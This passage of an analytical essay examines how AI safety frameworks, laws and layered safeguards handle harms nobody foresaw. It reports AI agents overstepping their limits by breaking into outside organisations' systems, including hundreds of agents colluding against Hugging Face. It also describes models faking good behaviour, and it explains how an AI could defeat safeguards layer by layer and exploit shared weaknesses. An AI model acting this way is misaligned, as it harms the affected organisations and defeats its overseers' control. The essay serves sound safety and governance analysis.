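The team behind the repository also helped to run a large expert survey, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated the same 24 categories. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant, for example, more than a million deaths or losses above $100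 billion.

On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe above 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks, assuming that governments and companies took no new measures. Dangerous capabilities, a category that includes cyber-offence and deception, had the highest estimate at 21.5 percent, which fell to 12 percent with practical, cost-effective measures. The experts gave these estimates about eight months before the Hugging Face breach, a harm of the type they had ranked highest.

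The percentages themselves deserve less weight. The experts had no track record as forecasters, many had volunteered, and each rated only the risks in their own field, where people may be more worried. Domain experts also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do. The 24 figures can't be added together, because one disaster might count under several headings.

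The study's main limitation for unknown harms is that everyone rated a fixed list of 24 categories, and the experts also chose their three greatest concerns from that list. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the categories may leave out some outcomes. Even a harm on the list can be overlooked, as AI welfare shows. The experts had to rate it on a scale that measured harm to people and institutions, and several said their scores reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues omit those ratings from their main charts and warn readers not to take the low scores as a sign that the risk is unimportant.

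### What tests and forecasts missed

Besides relying on lists, developers test models before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap," in which models that do well on standard tests may do badly in use. In one medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, models with strong test results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers. The report also concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail, because people will use it for too many different things.

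*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a test of what a system can do is weak evidence of what it will try to do. In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, both companies were measuring how well their models could hack, but the harm came from where the models used that skill, which the scores did not measure. The paper also notes that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the tools and permissions that a system has in actual use. Companies can close part of this gap by testing under more realistic conditions, so that part is a neglected harm, but the part that comes from uses nobody has thought of would remain.

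Forecasts of what AI will be able to do have also been wrong, though the evidence for this is thinner. For example, Terence Tao's forecast about FrontierMath was wrong about the timing. Such errors leave people too little time to prepare, but they still know what to prepare for. The researchers who judged Betley's results made a more basic error, because they thought the outcome itself was unlikely.

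In August 2026, Cotra predicted that within six months AI agents would probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside the company that built them. She might be wrong, but if it happens, AI companies will not be able to say that nobody foresaw it.

### How much the record supports the sceptic

Only emergent misalignment gives the unknown-unknowns argument much support, and in that case the cause was unknown rather than the kind of harm. Collusion among hundreds of agents had at least been described in outline. The people in charge at both companies had thought about breaches like these and tried to prevent them. The two fatal Space Shuttle accidents also came from known hazards.

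Hindsight may exaggerate this pattern. In a database of 1,725 risks, it is easy to find one that resembles almost any incident, and an event seems more foreseeable once somebody has put it in a category. Without the survey by Betley's team, emergent misalignment might now look like something everyone expected. No such survey exists for the Hugging Face breach, but researchers in June 2026 might have been just as surprised to learn that 700 agents would attack another company together.

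The record is also biased, because it contains only what people noticed and chose to publish, and people are more likely to notice harms they are looking for. Anthropic recognised unauthorised access as soon as it searched for it. The same transcripts could contain a type of harm that nobody had described, and no reviewer would know to search for it. Unknown unknowns are therefore probably more common than three cases suggest, although nobody can say by how much.

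Most of the damage in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents came from dangers that the companies had already recognised. Routine work such as checking connections and following up warnings would probably have prevented much of it, and would have been cheaper than trying to imagine new dangers. The incidents are therefore not evidence that AI companies mainly need more imagination. But people could discover these harms afterwards and largely contain them, so the incidents are weak evidence about whether an irreversible harm would also come from a danger already recognised.

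## How do today's AI safety frameworks and laws treat harms they do not list?

AI companies manage severe harms mainly with thresholds, a form of the if-then commitments that Bengio and colleagues called for. If tests show that a new model has a named dangerous capability, or comes close, the company has to apply stronger safeguards. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* used a simple form of this. Anthropic could release a model that was well short of every threshold, but it had to put ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) protections in place before releasing one that had crossed a threshold. These protections make the model harder to misuse or steal.

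If a framework sets no threshold for a danger, the company has no test for it, and the danger triggers no safeguards. Many safeguards triggered by a listed danger also protect against unlisted ones, which makes this gap less serious. For example, if a company secures a model against theft because it could help somebody make a pathogen, that security also keeps thieves from using the model for something nobody has thought of. But if a model is dangerous only because of a capability that nobody tests for, the company never adds that security.

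### The harms each document names

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework work much like Anthropic's policy. All three are voluntary, but two laws now overlap with them. The EU AI Act gives developers duties on systemic risk, and a code of practice published in July 2025 describes how to meet those duties. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish frameworks for catastrophic risk.

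| Document | Harms or dangerous capabilities it names |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Help with known types of chemical or biological weapon; help with new types; sabotage by misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research in fields such as AI and weapons |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | Biological and chemical capabilities; hacking; AI that improves AI |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment |
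| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| California's act, 2025 | Expert-level help with the same four types of weapon; cyberattacks and certain serious crimes by AI without human oversight; AI that evades its developer's or user's control |

The lists all include biological and chemical weapons but differ on much else. None of the four thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is about hacking, although Anthropic found in the same month that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. The closest is the sabotage threshold, which covers only sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely.

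Anthropic writes that its safety policy is "not designed to be comprehensive" and focuses on the catastrophic risks the company considers most important. It leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on social effects.

### How a danger gets onto a list

OpenAI has the most explicit test for which capabilities its framework covers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability qualifies only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

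OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* names five areas that could do severe harm but do not yet meet all the criteria:

- acting autonomously over long periods
- deliberately underperforming on tests
- replicating and adapting without human help
- undermining safeguards
- helping with nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI calls these Research Categories. It studies them and develops tests for them. They are in effect candidates for the main list, but somebody has to think of a danger before it can become one. Whether a danger is measurable also depends partly on how good the tests are. Read literally, the requirement that dangers be measurable would keep a capability that could kill millions off the main list until somebody worked out how to test for it.

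OpenAI had earlier aimed to do more than this. In an update for the Paris AI summit of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) included potential "unknown unknowns" among the risks its framework identified and evaluated. It said it looked for them with the same methods it used for named risks, including outside expert reviews and attempts to provoke a model's worst behaviour. These methods can find unforeseen risks, but they do not show how many remain.

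In the February 2025 version of its framework, Google DeepMind proposed to identify the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum capabilities each would require. Those minimums became the capability levels it tests for. The company can add levels, as it did for harmful manipulation in September 2025, but this method sets no level for a harm if no one can foresee how a model would cause it.

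Anthropic has no fixed test for adding a danger to its safety policy. Its chief executive and the staff member responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors. The July 2026 version was the ninth in less than three years and the fifth that year, so Anthropic could probably add a newly discovered danger within weeks. It can weaken a threshold just as quickly. In October 2024, it decided that an AI's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger further testing instead of automatically requiring the stricter ASL-3 safeguards, because it had concluded that the levels of ability it first had in mind did not call for them.

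A danger can be hard to recognise even when a framework names it. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This threshold may nevertheless protect against unlisted harms better than the others do. Anthropic tracks AI research partly because rapid progress could quickly bring about all the other listed threats "and more". It also recommends that any developer whose model crosses the threshold make a strong argument that no user, even one backed by a powerful state, has become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This standard covers every route to catastrophe, including those nobody has named.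 However, the people writing the argument still have to think of the routes, and Anthropic does not promise to meet the standard itself.

### When a danger fits no category

Anthropic addresses other dangers mainly through its Risk Report, which it has committed to publishing every three to six months. In each report, it must explain how it chose which threats to assess, cover the threats behind its four thresholds and any other material threats, and assess the overall risk. An employee who discovers a new danger can therefore raise it through this process, but the policy does not specify how the company must respond. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it may pause development whenever it thinks this is appropriate.

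In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a danger that only partly fitted the company's risk categories. OpenAI tracked hacking, but the undermining of safeguards was still only a candidate for tracking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published that August, concluded that the company needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not covered all training and use of models with access to tools.

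OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and isolated its research systems more strictly. It extended monitoring to all such training, and to all evaluations, in which its more capable models used tools. If the monitors flag a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

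OpenAI took some of these measures because of its hacking threshold, as it thought that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level. But it was also responding to the incident itself. For harms outside its categories, OpenAI relied on its own judgment, and it made many of these changes only after something had gone wrong.

OpenAI promised to revise its Preparedness Framework. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, argued that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule. Its news page, *Safety*, listed no new Preparedness Framework between October 7 and November 9, so the 2025 version was probably still in force.

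### What the laws require

The AI Act may cover some harms that nobody has foreseen. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects. A regulator could argue that a model used by hundreds of millions of people poses a systemic risk through its reach alone, before anyone can say what the harm would be. The Act also presumes that a model belongs in the most capable class once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, so the developer's duties can begin before anyone identifies a dangerous capability.

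Of the five documents in the table, the code of practice provides most clearly for unlisted harms. Developers who sign it must assess the four named risks for every model the duties cover. They must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, taking into account the model's features and what people have learned from similar models. Their testing must include open-ended tests meant to reveal unexpected behaviour.

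But the code relies on the developer to search for new risks. The developer must analyse each one its staff find and decide whether it is acceptable, but it has no duty to assess risks they miss. The code therefore lengthens the list of risks, and it protects against unlisted harms only through general duties such as security and incident reporting.

California's definition of catastrophic risk is much narrower. It covers foreseeable risks that a single incident of a type listed in the table will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. If a popular model gave subtly wrong medical advice that killed thousands of patients, the definition would probably not cover their deaths. The list makes it easier for a company to know what it must do, but it leaves out other types of harm until the legislature adds them.

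### Risks that no company owns

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, of December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy, with its own scale from low to critical. The April 2025 revision removed persuasion, and OpenAI said it would deal with it through its rules for users and its investigations of misuse. A commentary on the revision, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that a company needs to track a risk long before it becomes a problem. It also argued that society could not cope with persuasion at the level the first framework had called critical, even with advance warning.

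In May 2026 OpenAI restored the risk as "harmful manipulation" in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European rules. The European code is the more likely reason, because California's definition does not mention manipulation. OpenAI described its approach to manipulation as exploratory. It also kept the Preparedness Framework, which still omits persuasion, and called it the foundation for managing the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026).

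*Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, by the risk researcher Andrew Maynard in The Future of Being Human, compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Maynard defines an orphan risk as one that matters to society but that no institution has taken responsibility for managing. He concludes that four things decide whether a risk stays in a company's own framework: how easily people can measure it, how severe it is, how easily someone can audit the response, and how much the response would disadvantage the company against its competitors. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and those that regulators select for it the "safety differential".

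Slow harms are especially likely to go uncovered. Suppose a chatbot encourages a habit that costs each of 200 million users $100 a year. The total is $20 billion a year, well below OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions, though it would reach $200 billion in a decade. The harm would not be immediate, and if people could eventually break the habit, it would not be irreversible either.

The persuasion case supports Maynard's claim that regulators can put a risk back on a company's list. It is weaker evidence that companies choose risks by his four filters, because documents seldom show why a company left a risk out. Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold also shows that a company will sometimes include a risk that is hard to measure. Maynard rewrote the paper from a draft he had produced with Claude Fable 5, a model made by one of the four companies he studied.

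Somebody has already described orphan risks, so they are not unknown unknowns. But they suggest that discovering a harm may not be enough to get it added to a company's framework. A safety team that identified a new type of harm might also have to show that people could measure it.

### Does the 2025 criticism still hold?

The most direct criticism of company frameworks on this point comes from Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligent AI, published their review in a 2025 series, but the authors speak only for themselves. They think a framework should manage the threats people understand, improve understanding of the rest, and allow for threats nobody yet understands. For someone crossing a minefield, this means avoiding the mines a detector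 finds, building a better detector, and avoiding the mines it cannot find.

The review assessed five documents, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most made some attempt to manage threats that people understood, and a few supported research that might reveal more. Provision for threats not yet understood was "largely absent". The review argues that mature industries assume they have probably missed something important, and prepare both to find it and to prevent a catastrophe if they don't find it in time. Oil companies, for example, investigate accidents and near misses partly to move risks from "unknown" to "known".

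In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to making a compelling case that no threat it had left unexamined posed a substantial risk. But it left highly persuasive AI out of the policy's commitments because nobody understood it well enough. Collman and colleagues reply that if a risk is poorly understood, a company should estimate a wide range for it rather than leave it out.

They want companies to estimate the total risk from known and unknown causes, before and after safeguards, and to stop when that risk exceeds the benefits. Companies would have to estimate the chance of failing to anticipate a dangerous capability, of failing to detect it, and of lacking an adequate safeguard for it. None of the five companies had a process for making these estimates.

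At least three of the five documents judged are now out of date. OpenAI replaced its framework in April 2025, Google DeepMind revised its own that September, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Anthropic's new policy addresses some of the criticism by requiring Risk Reports that state how much risk remains after safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic describes the reports as quantifying risk across all its deployed models. But the policy sets no maximum acceptable risk and does not require an allowance for threats the company has missed. Outside reviewers must consider whether a report contains enough information to assess the "identified risks", and recommend ways to reduce them. They may criticise the reasoning more widely, but the policy does not require anyone to ask them to look for missing threats.

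OpenAI's waiting list and the code's open-ended testing mainly improve the mine detector. The monitoring OpenAI introduced in August 2026 comes closer to what the review called for, because it looks for any attempt to defeat safeguards, whatever its purpose. Anthropic has a similar goal for its own AI development, which it calls "eyes on everything". It aims to log all critical activity and use AI to search the logs for trouble, though this is a public goal and not a firm commitment. Monitoring helps only if a person or program recognises a problem in time, and Collman and colleagues criticise the frameworks for depending on that.

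So their main criticism still largely holds, though their remedy, a published estimate of the missing part of the risk, is open to doubt. NASA's engineers could calculate that part for rockets from past records, but AI companies have no such records, and an invented figure might only make a framework look more rigorous. The critics accept that the figure would be a guess and want it published so that others can challenge it. They say they expect superintelligent AI to end in disaster if it is built with today's understanding, so they would probably reject any low number a company produced. A company could meet part of their demand without giving a number by naming the threats it has decided not to study.

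Safety standards require a manufacturer to state what a product is for, who will use it and where before listing any threats. The maker of an infusion pump can do this and use the answers to look for hazards. But a general-purpose AI model has no single use to start from, a gap that Ziosi and colleagues identify in a report hosted by Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative. Most existing AI standards are written for systems with a purpose about as narrow as the pump's. Safety standards also require the manufacturer to decide beforehand how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic instead decides in each Risk Report whether the benefits justify the risks it has found, which makes it easier to accept whatever level of risk it finds.

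The paper warns that where it lists few unsolved problems, the area may be too poorly understood for anyone to state the problems clearly. Likewise, a framework could have only one or two entries for a whole field of risk because that field is poorly understood.

### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It gave up that commitment because of what it calls a collective action problem, in which the danger to society depends on all developers together. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to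 prepare for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that cross the threshold for automated research. If it has clear evidence of a significant lead, it will delay unless it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have contained that risk, it will delay until it matches them.

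Only a listed threshold could trigger Anthropic's old commitment to pause, so the commitment did not cover an unlisted danger that appeared on its own. But a pause delays unlisted harms as well as listed ones, so the commitment would have helped most if unforeseen dangers tended to appear in the same models as listed ones. That seems quite likely, since a model good enough to help with new weapons is probably good at many other things.

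The argument about competitors has some force, but it is hard to test. OpenAI paused work on its most capable models in September 2026 to improve safety and security, and it says the pause hurt its competitive position. So a leading company can stop for a short time without agreement from the rest, but this is weak evidence about whether one could keep up the longer pause that a serious unsolved safety problem might require.

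In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, considers it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. But GovAI is also concerned that other companies will use the policy change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and it notes that the new reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

Anthropic has another reason for making its rules less specific, which bears more directly on unlisted harms. When it replaced fixed tests in 2024, it argued that tests chosen in advance may miss emerging risks. It now also considers fixed lists of future safeguards too rigid, and prefers to ask what argument a developer should have to make. The case for this is much like the case for leaving gaps in a contract, because a developer can address a newly discovered danger in an argument, which a fixed test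 does not allow. But somebody has to judge the argument. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of a good one, and thinks that third parties should ultimately decide. Its policy requires an outside review only when a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public report omits important information, or when the Trust asks for one.

In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also argues for acting before the rules are complete. It urges governments to establish the safeguards people already agree on and strengthen them as they learn.

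### Thresholds without a named harm

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a different kind of threshold. The industry would set limits on general capability, and developers could pass each one only after showing that they had sufficient safeguards. The proposal would measure capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. To pass the first limit, developers would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model.

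A threshold of this kind can work even if nobody has thought of a particular harm. The AI Act's limit of 10^25 operations has the same advantage, though it measures the computation used to train a model, while OpenAI would measure the trained model's performance. But perplexity is another way of expressing the training loss, which is a poor guide to a model's particular abilities. A model can also become more capable without predicting text any better, for example by reasoning for longer before it answers. The other tests would have to catch such gains, and somebody would have to choose them. At the end of November, OpenAI's proposal was not in force, and the company had not explained who would enforce it.

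## Do layered safeguards work against harms nobody foresaw?

Thresholds determine when a company must add safeguards, but the safeguards themselves have to provide the protection. Since none of them is perfect, developers combine several, an approach engineers call defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists it among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind applies it to misuse. Engineers have relied on it for decades, partly because they expected to overlook things.

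### Defence in depth in reactors and aircraft

The idea of layered safeguards comes from warfare, where an army with several defensive lines can still slow an attacker who breaks through one. Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, use a ship's engines to explain the engineering version. A ship with four fairly reliable engines is less likely to lose all power than a ship with one engine, however good. Using different types of engine lowers the risk further. In 1957, the predecessor of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission applied this thinking to reactors, arguing that even if an accident destroyed the core, the public would be safe unless two more lines of defence also failed (NRC, 2016).

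*Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels of defence. Each level after the first takes effect if the one before it fails.

1. Careful design and construction prevent faults.
2. Control systems detect faults and return the plant to normal.
3. Safety systems handle the accidents that designers planned for, such as a broken coolant pipe.
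4. Staff limit a severe accident, above all by protecting the containment structure around the reactor.
5. The authorities shelter or evacuate people nearby.

Aviation has similar layers against collisions. Controllers keep aircraft apart, an onboard device warns the pilots if the controllers make a mistake, and the pilots can also look out of the window.

The NRC values layered safeguards partly because they protect against failures nobody foresaw. It tells plant operators that defence in depth is an effective way to allow for "unknown and unforeseen failure mechanisms", which no risk analysis includes. In *Use of Defense in Depth in Risk-Informing NMSS Activities*, the NRC's advisers ask "what if we are wrong?" to justify the extra layers.

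### Safeguards that do not need a named harm

Some safeguards work only against harms that somebody has identified. To build a filter for questions about weapons, a developer has to decide what such questions look like, usually by collecting examples. Even an excellent filter does nothing about a harm that nobody thought to collect examples of.

General safeguards limit what a system can do or how far damage can spread, so they don't depend on anyone predicting what will go wrong. An AI system with no internet connection cannot break into another company's computers, whatever leads it to try. A staged release limits how many people a fault can affect. Staff can switch off a misbehaving system before they understand it. A hospital that can go back to paper records can recover from losing its software, whatever caused the loss.

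Suppose a developer uses three filters that catch only harms on a list, plus one general safeguard that works against any harm. Each fails 10 percent of the time against the harms it is meant to stop. If they fail independently, a listed harm gets past all four once in 10,000 cases. A harm nobody foresaw isn't on the list, so it can be stopped only by the general safeguard, which fails one time in ten.

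The IAEA's levels have a similar division. Engineers design the third-level safety systems around a list of accidents, each representing a group of similar ones. After studying severe accidents, they added emergency procedures based on symptoms. Operators who see that the fuel is losing its cooling can add water without first working out what broke, and the IAEA notes that any source of fresh water might do. This is possible because serious reactor accidents threaten a few basic functions: controlling the power, cooling the fuel and confining the radioactive material. In the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), reviewers check whether a plant's defences are comprehensive by looking for whatever could threaten each function, which is easier than trying to imagine every accident.

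Height gives an airliner the same kind of protection. In 1982 all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 stopped over Indonesia. The crew did not know they had flown into volcanic ash, but the plane was high enough to glide while they kept trying to restart the engines, and they succeeded once they were clear of the ash. A general safeguard that stopped a severe, fast-moving harm its designers never had in mind would refute the sceptic's revised premise. This case comes close, but engineers had planned for engine failure for decades, so the ash was an unexpected cause of a familiar kind of harm.

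### What independence is worth

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in AI "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". If the layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail is found by multiplying their failure rates, so even poor layers can provide good protection together. In *PRA Nuclear Power Safety*, the Union of Concerned Scientists gives the example of a reactor that has lost its normal water supply and has five backup systems. The best of them fails 12 percent of the time and the worst 95 percent, but the chance that all five fail is only about 0.3 percent.

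Independent layers are also easier to check. By the rule of three, a developer with a single safeguard would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to show that it fails no more than once in 10,000 cases. Four independent layers achieve the same overall failure rate if each fails 10 percent of the time, and a few hundred tests per layer can establish the 10 percent rate fairly well.

A common-cause failure can remove most of this advantage. Take the four layers that each fail 10 percent of the time. If they are independent, all four fail together with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000 cases. Now suppose that 5 percent of each layer's failures come from a single cause that defeats all four at once, such as a power cut. This happens with probability 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 percent. The remaining failures, 9.5 percent for each layer, are still independent. The chance that all four fail is therefore

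0.05 × 0.1 + 0.095⁴ ≈ 0.0051,

or about once in 200 cases, some fifty times worse. Engineers call this the beta-factor model, one of several that Rausand and Lundteigen cover in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*.

A fifth layer of the same quality would barely help, because the shared cause would defeat it too. Halving the share of failures that come from the shared cause would roughly halve the total. To cut the total to two in 10,000, the developer would have to reduce that share from 5 percent to 0.1 percent.

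A developer can look for shared causes of failure by testing all the layers on the same cases. In 1,000 cases, independent layers would probably never all fail together, but layers with this shared cause would do so about five times. Testing each layer separately would show a 10 percent failure rate whether or not the layers shared the cause. But joint tests reveal only causes that occur among the test cases, so layers that share a weakness in circumstances nobody foresaw will look independent.

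### Do AI safeguards share causes?

The NRC suspects that components may fail together when they have a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. An AI model and the AI that monitors it may well come from the same company, be trained on similar data and run on the same computers.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes evidence that such similarities matter. In a 1980s experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that programs written by people working separately often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and again found many shared failures. The paper also cites findings that models make more similar errors as they become more capable, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself. A company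 that uses one AI to write code, another to review it and a third to attack it may therefore have fewer than three independent layers of protection.

Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making the AI itself safe:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training rewards the answers they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI rates the answers, following written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
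- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find and alter the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** people split hard tasks into parts that weaker AIs can do, then train a stronger AI on the results.

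They then considered which of seven conditions could make each technique fail. "Perhaps" in the table marks cases they leave open or treat inconsistently.

| Condition | Techniques that could fail |
|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the technique's cost in money or performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; perhaps debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate; perhaps Scientist AI |
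| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, representation engineering; perhaps iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate; perhaps Scientist AI and iterated amplification |
| Narrow training causes emergent misalignment | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
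| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training, debate |
| Good behaviour in training carries over to new situations in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods, human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training, share five of the seven conditions, so combining them gives much less protection than three independent layers would. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only the last condition could make both fail. But Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained with debate, and nobody has established that the two techniques work together. Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it fails more often.

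Dung and Mai reached these judgments by argument rather than experiment, and call the analysis exploratory. They count a condition if it creates a real chance of failure, so two techniques that share a condition need not always fail together. The table therefore gives no figure to replace the 5 percent in the calculation. They also left out monitoring and other controls that work even when a model is badly trained, though they consider these promising.

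Those outer layers can also fail from the same cause. The misunderstanding behind Anthropic's three incidents removed the models' isolation. It also left them with a reason to treat real targets as fictional, because Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation. If somebody stole a model, or its developer published it for anyone to download, the damage would be greater, because the developer could no longer limit access to that copy, stage its release or switch it off. That one event would defeat three general safeguards and leave only the plans for recovery.

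Copies of a model add another shared cause of failure, since they all have the same flaws. Nuclear engineers face this problem with small reactors that share a site and perhaps a control room. The IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024) warns that if the safety analysis assumes only one reactor fails, the plant must withstand any cause that could disable several. For AI, the equivalent would be to plan for every copy misbehaving at once.

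Engineers physically separate safety equipment so that one fire cannot destroy all of it, and they vary its design so that one mistake cannot make all of it fail. An AI developer could similarly use a monitor built by another company and put the off switch on a network that the model cannot reach.

### When the system searches for gaps

Unlike a power cut, a human attacker can look for the weakest layer, and so can a capable AI system trying to get around its safeguards. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* notes that the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent, because they detect or delay an intruder and all depend on a response. If no guards come, an intruder can eventually get through them all.

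Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of getting past each of four layers. A system that has to defeat all four at once and learns nothing from its failures needs 10,000 attempts on average. If it can tell which layer stopped it and reuse whatever worked on the earlier ones, it needs about 40 attempts, or ten per layer. Several systems can also share what they learn, as OpenAI's supposedly separate agents did in July 2026.

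Such a system can also exploit any weakness the safeguards share. In the earlier calculation, the shared cause occurred by chance in 0.5 percent of cases, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time. A developer therefore cannot apply an independence figure measured on ordinary faults to a system that is searching for a way around the safeguards.

Repeated attempts give staff a chance to notice the problem. Of the 40 attempts in the example, about 36 are blocked. If staff investigate one blocked attempt in ten, chosen at random, the chance that they investigate none of the 36 is about 2 percent. This helps only if they treat a blocked attempt as a warning rather than as proof that the safeguards work.

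### Can extra layers cause accidents?

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in technologies whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. He doubted that adding safeguards was the solution, because more warnings and safeguards make the system more complex and may create new kinds of accident. At Chernobyl, for example, tests of a new safety system helped to cause the meltdown.

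Leveson told the trade magazine Control that accidents increasingly happen "even though nothing failed", because components that work as intended interact badly. A backup pump doesn't help if the first pump is working as designed but the design is flawed.

Having several layers can also make people careless about each one. The Union of Concerned Scientists, in *Plato's Perspective on Nuclear Power Plant Problems*, describes how the NRC let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio run with two known faults, partly because a backup would probably limit any accident. This would have been reasonable if the plant had only one fault. The IAEA says that having several layers does not justify running a plant without one of them.

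The main reply to Perrow came from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organisations with surprisingly few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts accepted that experience seemed to support his view, but pointed to air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on American aircraft carriers as exceptions. According to *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, the Navy performed very well on the carriers even though its crews were young and largely inexperienced and it replaced half of each ship's officers every year. *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) concluded that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled technology far more reliably than theories of organisation predict.

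This is good evidence against the claim that such systems must fail often, but weaker evidence about first encounters with a new danger, because the researchers chose organisations that were already succeeding and that repeat similar operations every day. Naval aviation also had many errors to learn from, although a contributor to *Organizing for Reliability* recalls the appeal of studying groups "in which the first error was the last trial". Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These totals are not adjusted for fleet size or the amount of flying, but the improvement is probably real. A developer of transformative AI could not accept hundreds of disasters as a way to learn.

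Perrow's objection also applies to some AI safeguards more than others. An AI monitor is another complicated system that has its own faults and may interact with the model it monitors in ways nobody expected. Removing a model's internet connection leaves fewer interactions that can go wrong. A developer who takes Perrow seriously would therefore put more effort into limiting what a model can access and less into adding monitors, though these limits make the model less useful.

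### When layers could cover every harm

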